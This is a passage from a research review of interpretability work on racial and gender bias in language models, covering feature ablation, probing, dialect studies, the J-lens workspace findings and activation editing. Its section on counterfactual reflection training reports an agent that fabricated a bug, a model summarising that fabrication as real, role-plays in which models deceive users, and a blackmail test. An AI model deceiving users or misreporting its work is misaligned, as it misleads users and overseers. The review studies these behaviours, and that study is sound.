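| Features switched off | Accuracy on names | Bias on jobs (bits) | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender labels** | | | |
| None | 87.3% | 0.686 | |
| Gender-name, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender-profession, by attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 | −3.5% |
| **Race labels** | | | |
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | |
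| Race-name, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race-name, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race-name, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Race-profession, by attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | −23.1% |
| Race-profession, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |

The best gender result combined a 6.1% fall in bias with a 0.8% rise in accuracy (from 87.3% to 88.0%). The scores for "CEO" and "supervisor" each fell by 0.54 bits, the change that results when a job goes from having the same label all 8 times to having it 7 times out of 8. The score for "cook" fell by 0.59 bits, and almost no other job changed. The improvement is therefore very small and came from roughly three labels out of 328.

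Switching off the race-name attribution features had a larger and broader effect, cutting bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. The scores for "sheriff" and "engineer" fell by 1.45 and 1.27 bits, but those for "janitor" and "carpenter" rose by 0.36 and 0.26, so the ablation made some stereotypes stronger.

Switching off other sets of features did harm. Without the race-profession correlation features, the model lost 14.5% of its accuracy on names and was no less biased. Switching off only the race-name features that appear on both lists nearly doubled the bias, to 1.784 bits out of a possible 2, which means that the model gave most jobs the same race almost every time. Yet switching off the whole attribution set, which includes those same features, reduced bias. The effect of switching off a feature evidently depends on which others are switched off with it.

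For education, switching off attribution features raised the score by 75.5%, because the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. It had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, and afterwards it gave them a bachelor's every time. Switching off correlation features worked better here, cutting the score by 30.7%. But that average includes a dubious change. The model went from always giving lawyers a doctorate to doing so 43% of the time, although American lawyers normally hold a doctoral-level law degree.

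In a separate test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of the 720 sentences, the pronoun's gender goes against the stereotype of the job, as when "she" refers to a mechanic. Switching off the gender-profession attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82% to 83%. This is more persuasive than the three changed labels. But all four ways of choosing the features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences by about 9 or 10 points, so the result is little evidence for attribution in particular.

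### Whether the mechanisms are independent

Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotyping and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but they also describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition. These claims cannot both be fully true for race.

Their results do support a weaker claim, that recognition and stereotyping can each be reduced with little effect on the other. Switching off the race-name attribution features reduced stereotyping by a third and barely affected recognition. Switching off the race-profession correlation features damaged recognition without reducing stereotyping. If a single mechanism produced both, damaging it should have reduced both.

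This is not enough to show that recognising a group and stereotyping it are independent. The features that reduced race stereotyping most were those chosen for their influence on labelling names, which suggests that both tasks use them. Recognition may have survived because the model had other ways to reach the right label, or because the gradient estimates exaggerated what those features contributed. The gender features were also not very specific to gender. Attribution features from the education task, which has no questions about gender, cut gender bias by almost 10%, more than the gender features did.

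The order of the labels is a bigger problem. When the model wrote the label first ("White - Jack" instead of "Jack - White"), every ablation of race features *increased* race bias and reduced accuracy. Because the separation between recognising a group and stereotyping it disappears in this order, it looks like a property of the name-first format, and a recruiter's assistant would use neither format.

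It is also unclear what the successful features represent. The strongest ones respond to dates, numbers, computer code and technical prose, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model links formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. That is possible, but the prompts are bare lists of words and contain no formal prose. Some of the features may just help the model write a tidy list. Switching off the gender-profession attribution features raised the output's perplexity (its unpredictability to another language model) by 70.5%, a sign of messier formatting. But switching off the race-name features raised it by only 3.4%, so untidy output doesn't explain the best race result.

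In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the effects went in the same direction but differed in size. Attribution ablations cut its gender bias by about 24% and its race bias by at most 4%. Before ablation, it recognised the race of only 61.8% of names, so there was less recognition to preserve.

Above all, the task is word pairing. The prompt requires the model to assign a race to "janitor" and doesn't let it decline, which would be the best answer. The model picks a group for a job, whereas a discriminatory decision judges a person by their group. The experiment doesn't test whether a decision about a person would change if only their group changed, so a model could assign races evenly to "engineer" and still mark down a Black engineer's application because of race.

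Recognition and stereotyping could be separated even if they were entangled, at least in a linear setting. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a projection can erase one concept from a set of activations and exactly preserve their linear relation to another, provided that the two concepts don't lie along the same directions. Suppose a stereotype varies along (1, 0) and recognition along (1, 1). Subtracting everything along the stereotype's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which distorts recognition. Mapping each pair (a, b) to (b, b) instead erases the stereotype by sending (1, 0) to (0, 0), and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The guarantee covers only what a linear classifier can detect, and a language model's later layers are not linear. Such a method would be useful because, as *Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues,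 a model needs factual gender signals to answer questions correctly and to handle languages such as German and Czech, which mark gender in many more words than English does.

### What group features contain, and how a search can miss them

The features or neurons that respond to a group often represent much more than its name. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for individual neurons associated with race in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and identified the words that each neuron made more likely. Some neurons promoted group terms, such as "Black" and "African". Others promoted Chinese surnames, Caribbean countries or, for Native Americans, the vocabulary of colonialism. In clinical notes, direct statements of race brought up mostly group terms, while indirect hints, such as a patient's language or country of origin, brought up mostly places and nationalities.

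Hu and colleagues then reversed the neurons' contributions, which changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place. They had selected neurons based on what the neurons represented rather than how they affected the output. Shan and Mueller's correlation features, which were chosen similarly, did badly at reducing race bias. The remaining bias may therefore have come from neurons the search missed, so it doesn't show that recognition and stereotyping are inseparable.

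A search for features can also miss information that the model contains. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that race information inside a model affected its credit decisions. But a search through the roughly 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder found none for race, even when the features were ranked in a way that controlled for the applicants' credit-relevant details. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have been too small to isolate it.

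Results can depend on which autoencoder the researchers use. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) switched off features one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, using two autoencoder suites trained on the model. The average effect was a slight reduction in measured bias with one suite and almost exactly zero with the other, though individual ablations pushed bias in both directions. No feature in any of the four suites they tried across three models had a stable effect across social categories such as age, disability and gender. That fits Shan and Mueller's finding that a set of features that helps with one kind of bias may worsen another. It also means that Shan and Mueller's figures describe Gemma-2-9B as analysed with one particular set of autoencoders. They could not repeat the ablations on Llama models because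 the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use.

### Where a stereotype is readable and where it acts

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also asked at what depth in a model stereotypes can be detected and at what depth they influence the answer. Their test items are short stories, each with a question. In one, a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is the grandson, and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather. The items cover six social categories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish.

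To find which layers this information can be read from, the researchers gave the models each story with either the correct or the stereotyped answer attached, and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two apart. The probes did best in the middle layers or somewhat later, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 21 to 23 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

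To find where it acts, they ran each model on pairs of prompts, such as a story with and without the deciding sentence. At each layer, they used gradients to estimate how much the difference between the two activations moved the model towards the right answer. The estimated influence was greatest at the last layer in all three models. The distance between the two peaks was 36% of the network's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama.

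This is good evidence that the layer where a stereotype is easiest to read is a poor guide to where it affects the output. An engineer who edited the layer with the most accurate probe could be editing the wrong layer. The late peak is less surprising than it sounds, though, because the model converts the last layer's activation directly into words, and a gradient estimate is most reliable when little computation remains. The peaks also don't show that early layers have no influence, since the later layers are computed from them.

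The gap also doesn't separate recognition from stereotyping, because the probe distinguishes a correct answer from a stereotyped one, and both answers name a member of the same family. The model could recognise "grandfather" as an old man at any depth without affecting the result. The experiment separates whether information is readable from whether it is influential, which is the distinction between v and w in the two-number example. The same distinction would apply equally to information unrelated to groups.

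### Different treatment without a racial label

Evidence from dialect suggests that stereotyping does not depend on recognition, because a model can treat speakers differently even when it fails to recognise their group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or dialect. For dialect, the team translated requests from standard American English into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". A native speaker checked all 546 components of the translated prompts and corrected two.

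When asked separately to guess the user's race from dialect alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Black" 14.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 9.7%, and OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, never. Yet OLMo-2's advice differed the most between the two dialects. In the three advice tasks, the ratio of its outcomes for the African American English version to those for the standard version was 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92, where 1 would mean equal treatment.

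So a model can respond to how a person speaks without assigning the person a race, at least when asked. The dialect acts as a proxy for race. Removing every trace of the label "Black" from OLMo-2 might not change these differences, because the wording itself could be producing them. Translation had lowered the reading level of the requests by about two-thirds of a school grade. In a regression on the dialect prompts alone, reading level predicted the advice in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

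The finding is weaker as evidence about what OLMo-2 represents internally. Even when a prompt stated that the user was Black, OLMo-2 identified the user as Black only 65.1% of the time, so it was bad at the guessing task in general. Tonneau and colleagues caution that a model's answer to a question about race is not direct evidence of its internal representations. A model might automatically use a concept that it can't report. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether OLMo-2 tracks the speaker's race without reporting it.

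When models inferred a user's race, that inference mattered more than the race the cue was meant to signal. With the prompt and reading level held constant, GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 depending on whether it inferred that the user was Black or White. The intended race made a difference of only $238, which was not statistically significant. Recognition and treatment were therefore linked in that task, although OLMo-2 shows that a model can treat groups unequally without reporting a racial label.

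The study also found that the result of a swap test can depend on which cue is swapped. Responses to Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while responses to the same group correlated at only about 0.66 when the type of cue differed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues pointed to bias in opposite directions. A tester who swaps only names could conclude that a model favours Black users, while another who swaps dialects could conclude the reverse.

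### Different internal signals with equal hiring rates

Biased associations might also sit inside a model without changing its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in the way three models represent a person's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave a direction e. The expertise score of any later text is how far its activation h extends along e:

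E = h · e / ‖e‖.

They then tested whether the expertise direction, e, affects hiring decisions, using 111 résumés for an IT job. Steering against it reduced the share of candidates that Gemma-2-9B would hire from 78.4% to 52.7%, and the share that Llama-3-8B would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. This experiment differs from editing group directions, because e represents expertise. Steering shows only that a model responds to a large artificial change to its activations. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction cannot simply be the model's measure of a good applicant.

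In a second task, users asked work questions and added a detail about themselves, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." Fuentes and Mueller report that expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level of the answers varied much less, except with income. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, which isn't the usual stereotype. However, in the caption to their main chart, they report no significant differences by race or gender, which makes the race and gender differences in the hidden expertise scores hard to rely on.

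The hiring results have the same problem. When the researchers changed the names on the résumés to suggest a different race or gender, hiring rates stayed almost the same. The largest gap in any model was four résumés out of 111. The researchers say in the main text that internal signals nevertheless differed between groups, but they report in the appendix that the expertise scores did not differ significantly either. On those figures, the hiring task shows no clear dissociation, because the models treated the groups about equally by both measures.

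If internal scores differed clearly between groups but hiring rates were equal, the difference could be a latent bias that a different prompt or further training might bring out, as Fuentes and Mueller worry. It could also be harmless, like the group information that had no effect on the hiring score when w·v was 0. To tell which, researchers would have to change the internal score by the amount that separates the groups, not by a large steering push, and see whether any decisions changed. They would also need to record the model's probability of answering "Yes", since a shift like the one for professors and nurses might not change its answers.

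## Concepts a model can report and concepts it uses automatically

OLMo-2 gave different advice to speakers of different dialects, yet when asked to guess a user's race from dialect alone, it never answered "Black". A model could behave this way if the information it can put into words were partly separate from the information it acts on. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published evidence of such a division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that a small part of Claude's activations carries the concepts it can report and reason with, while much of its routine processing runs without that part. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares this to the difference between a plan a person can describe and the adjustments of posture the person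 never notices.

The "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many specialised brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their experiments are relevant to group terms because they test whether the representation behind a word also drives behaviour.

### Building the Jacobian lens

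A language model turns its final activation into text by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives a score to every token (a word or piece of one) in the vocabulary. Researchers can also apply W_U to an activation from the middle of the model, a method called the logit lens. The result is often gibberish because the remaining layers would normally have transformed that activation first.

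The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, stands in for the missing layers with an average of what they do. Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the activation at layer ℓ and records how much each number in the final activation changes, both at that word and at later words. Doing this for every number gives a table of effects, which mathematicians call a Jacobian matrix. The table differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts and all the positions in them:

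J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The averaging removes uses of the information that are peculiar to one text. It keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model write a certain word, now or later. The read-out is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

J_ℓ maps the activation to the final layer, norm rescales it as the model normally does, W_U scores the tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

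The same matrices give each token its own direction at each layer. If u_t is the row of W_U that scores token t, the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ is v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small push in this direction raises the token's score more, averaged over contexts, than a push of the same size in any other direction.

For example, suppose a model's activation in a middle layer is h = (3, 1, 5), and the later layers, on average, swap the first two numbers and drop the third, so J_ℓh = (1, 3, 0). If W_U scores "French" by the first final number and "Spanish" by the second, the J-lens gives "Spanish" a 3 and "French" a 1, or about 88% and 12% after softmax (ignoring normalization and all other words). The logit lens applies W_U directly to (3, 1, 5), so it would wrongly rank "French" above "Spanish".

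At this layer, the vector for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "French" is (0, 1, 0). To swap the languages, a researcher exchanges the activation's coordinates along these two vectors, which turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). The lens now gives "French" a higher score than "Spanish". But the third number is still 5, so the swap won't affect any part of the model that uses that number to recognise Spanish in a particular task.

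In a real model, the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has numbers, so infinitely many mixtures of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow no negative amounts and usually at most 25 vectors, which is roughly how many they found to be active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set, which gradient pursuit finds approximately, and the remainder is everything else. The vectors in a mixture together explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. They carry recognisable concepts only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that the read-outs are mostly noise, and after it they become predictions of the next word.

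### The part of a concept that reaches the answer

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

That result is unsurprising, because the vectors come from effects on words. The researchers then tested whether the rest of a concept's representation would work as well. They recorded the activation after a request to talk about each concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector held only 6% to 7% of its variance. They scaled the two parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they held the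 relevant J-space coordinates fixed, the 5% fell to zero.

Scaling the parts to the same size favours the J-space. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so a part with 6% or 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder before scaling. The comparison shows that a push inside the J-space has far more effect than an equal push outside it, but not that the J-space produces nearly all of the effect in an unedited model.

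The J-space also carries reasoning steps that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping the vector's J-space part changed the model's top answer to the one matching the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. Most of the remainder's influence had evidently passed through the J-space in later layers.

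Gurnee and colleagues report that swapping the unspoken step takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer does. They offer this as evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", in which case the swap would just insert the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds this convincing in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). But he adds that when his team reproduced the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

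Many different operations can use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, the category closest to a group term, and in none with numbers. The researchers can't tell whether the model does arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a form that the vectors for single tokens miss.

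### Spanish passages and line lengths

The clearest evidence for a second route comes from passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish with various requests, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations:

| Request | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
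| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Check for a switch of language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the language the model named and the answers it reached by reasoning from that language on essentially every trial. It had little effect on continuation or the detection of a foreign sentence. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, so finding the concept in the J-space did not indicate whether the task depended on it.

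The swap changed activations only at the words of the question, not in the passage, so a model continuing the text could still draw on the Spanish there. That would bypass the edited concept, but it wouldn't show that the model stores "Spanish" twice at the same place.

A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. Claude read text broken into lines of roughly equal length, and the researchers asked it to continue the text, give the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. In one example, Claude gave the length as "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" and the first letter from F to S. But when Claude continued the text, it broke the line in about the right place with or without the swap, and the lens showed no numbers. The results were similar across eleven passages.

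So the model uses the length of a line to decide where to break it, without putting that length into the form it reports from. When a question calls for the number, the same information appears in the J-space. (The swap's failure during continuation is partly trivial, since there were no active number vectors to exchange. The evidence for a separate route is that the model still broke the lines correctly.)

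Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with British spelling. Claude continued a British passage with "colour", though the dialect's name appeared in the J-lens at few or no positions. When they asked Claude which dialect the passage used, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. They made no swap here, so this shows only that the model can follow a dialect without preparing to name it. Unlike OLMo-2 with African American English, Claude could name the dialect when asked.

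They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between words, which links British spellings to the names of Commonwealth countries in the surrounding text. Its weights suggest it passes on concepts such as "Australian" and "Canadian". The researchers speculate that it helps the model work out which speaker comes from which country. If it does, a spelling could put a nationality into the model's activations even when nobody has asked about nationality.

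### What this would mean for group terms

If "woman" works like "spider", the model uses the same representation to name the concept and to reason deliberately with it. When an assistant reads applications and works out whom to invite, any step that uses the concept "woman" could draw on the same representation that lets the assistant find a woman's folder. Swapping "woman" for "man" throughout would change which folder it finds as well as how it reasons, so separating the two by editing the concept looks difficult.

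They can still be separable even if they share a representation, as the two-number example showed. "Spanish" was present while the model continued a passage but apparently had no effect on the continuation. The separation would have to depend on which later steps use the concept.

The line-length experiment suggests that a model might use an applicant's sex or race automatically, as it uses the length of a line, without the group term appearing in the J-space. Removing the word "Black" from its reports, or even the vector for "Black" from its activations, would then leave the influence of race in place. An engineer who checked only the J-lens could wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

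It is hard to guess which of these applies to hiring. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write, and tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest version of this removal barely affected judging the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage, but it reduced two-step reasoning almost to zero. A quick yes-or-no verdict on a résumé seems more like judging sentiment than like working out how many legs the spider has. A written comparison of two candidates probably requires more of the J-space. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need it.

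At least some inferences about a person's group seem to pass through the J-space. In one ordinary text, the model's prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. With the J-space vectors removed, the model still wrote fluently, but its prediction no longer reflected that nationality.

Telling a model to disregard an applicant's race might not help much. In another experiment, Claude copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction about a concept, such as citrus fruits. The concept appeared in the J-space in most trials when the instruction merely mentioned it, and about as often when the instruction told Claude not to think about it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task was better at keeping it out, though traces remained. An instruction about race could therefore make "race" more active than no instruction would, and the wording may matter.

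Such an instruction may also change only the part of the model's representation that it can report. When researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the reading from a Python-code probe with its J-space component removed hardly changed. Across four experiments of this kind, the instruction shifted such readings by about one standard deviation at most, while text that actually had the property shifted them by three to six. If race behaved similarly, a model told to imagine an applicant as white could report the imagined race while the rest of its activations still reflected the original file.

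In a conversation that Gurnee and colleagues reuse from earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to making a real guess about a user. The user wrote in English about despair and drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. A tool that translates activations into sentences indicated that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian at those positions. The model may have held the guess in a form that the J-lens can't read, or the translation tool may have produced a false description. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because it treated the translation tool's findings as the correct answers.

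A model's explanation of its decision wouldn't settle what caused it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, point out in their commentary that people often misdescribe the causes of their own choices. They cite earlier work by the Anthropic team in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the sum. An assistant could likewise summarize an application accurately but be wrong about why it gave the score it did.

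### Training what a model would answer if interrupted

If a model reasons using representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took ten thousand tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5's ordinary training, had the model start each one, stopped it partway, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for a reflection that applied them to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflections without them. They trained it only on the words of the reflection and never rewarded it for finishing the task in a better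 way.

In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one, Haiku had to summarise a coding agent's progress from 27 long transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a bug and planted a fake one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), Haiku's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive a user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to win more business, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

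Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Removing 176 such vectors raised the trained model's dishonesty on the coding test back to 0.22 and left the untrained model at 0.25. This is good evidence that the new concepts produced the improvement on that test. The role-play results are less clear, because removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the increase was therefore probably unrelated to the training.

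Nanda likes the method but considers it weak support for J-space theory, since other theories of how language models work could also have led to it. The removal experiment seems more informative than the improvement, because it connects the changed behaviour to particular representations.

For hiring, the analogous training would interrupt a model while it was reading an application and teach it to explain that the applicant's race and sex have no bearing on her ability. The explanation might change the decision because the model's speech and reasoning are linked, although the same link makes a group concept hard to edit out. The training would presumably have less effect on a decision that bypasses the J-space. Reflections that kept mentioning race might also make the concept more active, as instructions did with citrus fruits. Gurnee and colleagues tested the method only on honesty, and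 they don't know how far it generalises.

### Reviews and replications

In his review, Nanda says the swaps give strong evidence for the main claim, that models store intermediate steps in a form that many later operations can use. He regards the J-lens as a rough approximation of that store, more useful for suggesting what a model might be doing than for confirming it. He expects false positives and thinks errors in the vectors matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. Removing the vector for "woman" would probably remove only a fraction of the concept, so a decision that stayed biased afterwards would not prove that an automatic route existed.

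*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies a ready-made J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. As Gemma processed the start of a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens can read an unspoken step earlier than the logit lens can. The article doesn't repeat any of the swaps on Gemma, so it adds no evidence about whether the model uses that step.

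In an attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the logit lens was better at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at this through most of Claude's layers, which they don't mind because they want the steps before the answer. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five places ahead, a test that should have suited it better. The attempt didn't include a search for unspoken steps or any swaps. Its results are a reason to doubt the lens in very small models, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such models have a workspace.

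In a theoretical analysis, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the J-lens mostly forecasts a few concepts that the model will express soon. If they are right, the lens may be weakest for concepts that affect a decision but that the model isn't about to mention, such as race when a polite assistant makes a biased assessment. They also propose a modified lens that reads out correct intermediate concepts more reliably.

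### Running the experiment on race and sex

No published study appears to have run these swaps on race, sex, age, religion or disability. Fuentes and Mueller come closest. They compared a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise with its answers, but didn't divide that estimate into the part the model can report and the rest. Applying the workspace results to group terms therefore means extrapolating from languages, spiders and line lengths, concepts that carry no stereotypes. A model may have learned group terms differently.

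A direct test could use the recruiter's two questions. Researchers would start with applications whose scores change when the applicant's race is changed, because otherwise there is no influence to trace. They would ask the model to find the Black applicant's folder, which tests whether it can report race, and to say whether she qualifies for a scholarship for Black students, which tests whether it can use race in reasoning that should depend on it. They would also ask it to score her application, which tests whether race affects a decision that shouldn't depend on it.

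Next, they would average the activations for files that describe Black applicants, subtract the average for otherwise identical files that describe white applicants, and split the difference into its J-space part and the remainder. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses gradient pursuit to break a direction into J-lens vectors in this way. They would then swap each part at every position, including those in the file, and record all three answers. The swaps should be the size of the natural difference between the files.

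Suppose that changing the applicant's race in the text lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.5. If swapping the J-space part alone lowers them by 0.4 and also changes which folder the model finds, the model uses the same representation to name race and to make the decision, and erasing it would damage both. If swapping the remainder lowers them by 0.4 while the J-space and the folder stay the same, the decision uses a representation of race that the model doesn't use for reporting. Swapping an irrelevant detail, such as the applicant's home town, would show how much any edit of that size moves the score.

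Demographic terms would be hard to interpret with the J-lens because each of its vectors belongs to a single token, whatever the token means in a given text. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black" because it is the first piece of "blackmail". The word can also mean a colour or be a surname, and "disabled" can describe a button on a screen. "Black woman" needs at least two tokens, and the lens gives an unordered list. If "Black" and "woman" both appeared while the model compared several applicants, a researcher couldn't tell whether they described the same person.

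Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to a given word, then averaged the activations just before the word would appear. This gave them vectors for about 12,700 words, including some that span several tokens. The template lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word, and replacing the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. For race, the passages could all lead up to "Black" as a description of a person, which should reduce confusion with the colour. But the template lens sometimes shows the eventual answer too early, instead of the steps leading to it. In a hiring test, it might show "reject" at a layer where the model was still processing the applicant's race.

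## Removing group information from a model's activations

If researchers could remove all information about race from a model's activations, they would not need to know which representation of race the model uses to make a decision. Several teams have tried this, and in one set of hiring tests the edit almost eliminated the bias. But in the two-number example, removing the group direction also stopped the model from finding the folder. Most of the teams measured only the model's decisions.

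### Moving each activation to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They began with synthetic descriptions of decisions, such as hiring and lending, that signal each person's race and sex. At each layer of the model, the method has four steps:

1. Average the activations over texts about one group, such as Black people, and over texts about the other, such as white people. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
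2. Subtract r₋ from r₊ and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot anyway count for less (a simple form of whitening). Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along u: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model later reads an application, replace each activation h with h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

The product h·u is the activation's position along u. Step 4 sets it to b and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, at every layer and every word.

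Suppose the average activation is (9, 8) for texts about Black people and (1, 2) for texts about white people, and both entries vary equally. The difference is (8, 6), so u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 12 and 2 along u, so their midpoint b is 7. An application has activation (12, 4) with a name that suggests a Black applicant and (4, −2) with a name that suggests a white one. The first lies at 12 along u, so the edit subtracts 5u, which is (4, 3). The second lies at 2, so the edit adds (4, 3). Both become (8, 1). The part of the model that decides and the part that names people now each receive the same numbers for both versions of the application.

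Ordinary ablation would set the position along u to 0. In this example activations centre on 7, so later layers would receive numbers unlike any they normally process. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They took the midpoint method, known as affine concept editing, from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024).

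The division in step 2 can leave some group information in the activations. If the two entries have standard deviations of 4 and 3, the difference (8, 6) becomes (2, 2), and u is about (0.71, 0.71). The edit then turns the two versions of the application into (9, 1) and (8, 2). These are much closer than before, but a later layer could still distinguish them. Karvonen and Marks kept the division because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general ability.

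### Hiring decisions before and after the edit

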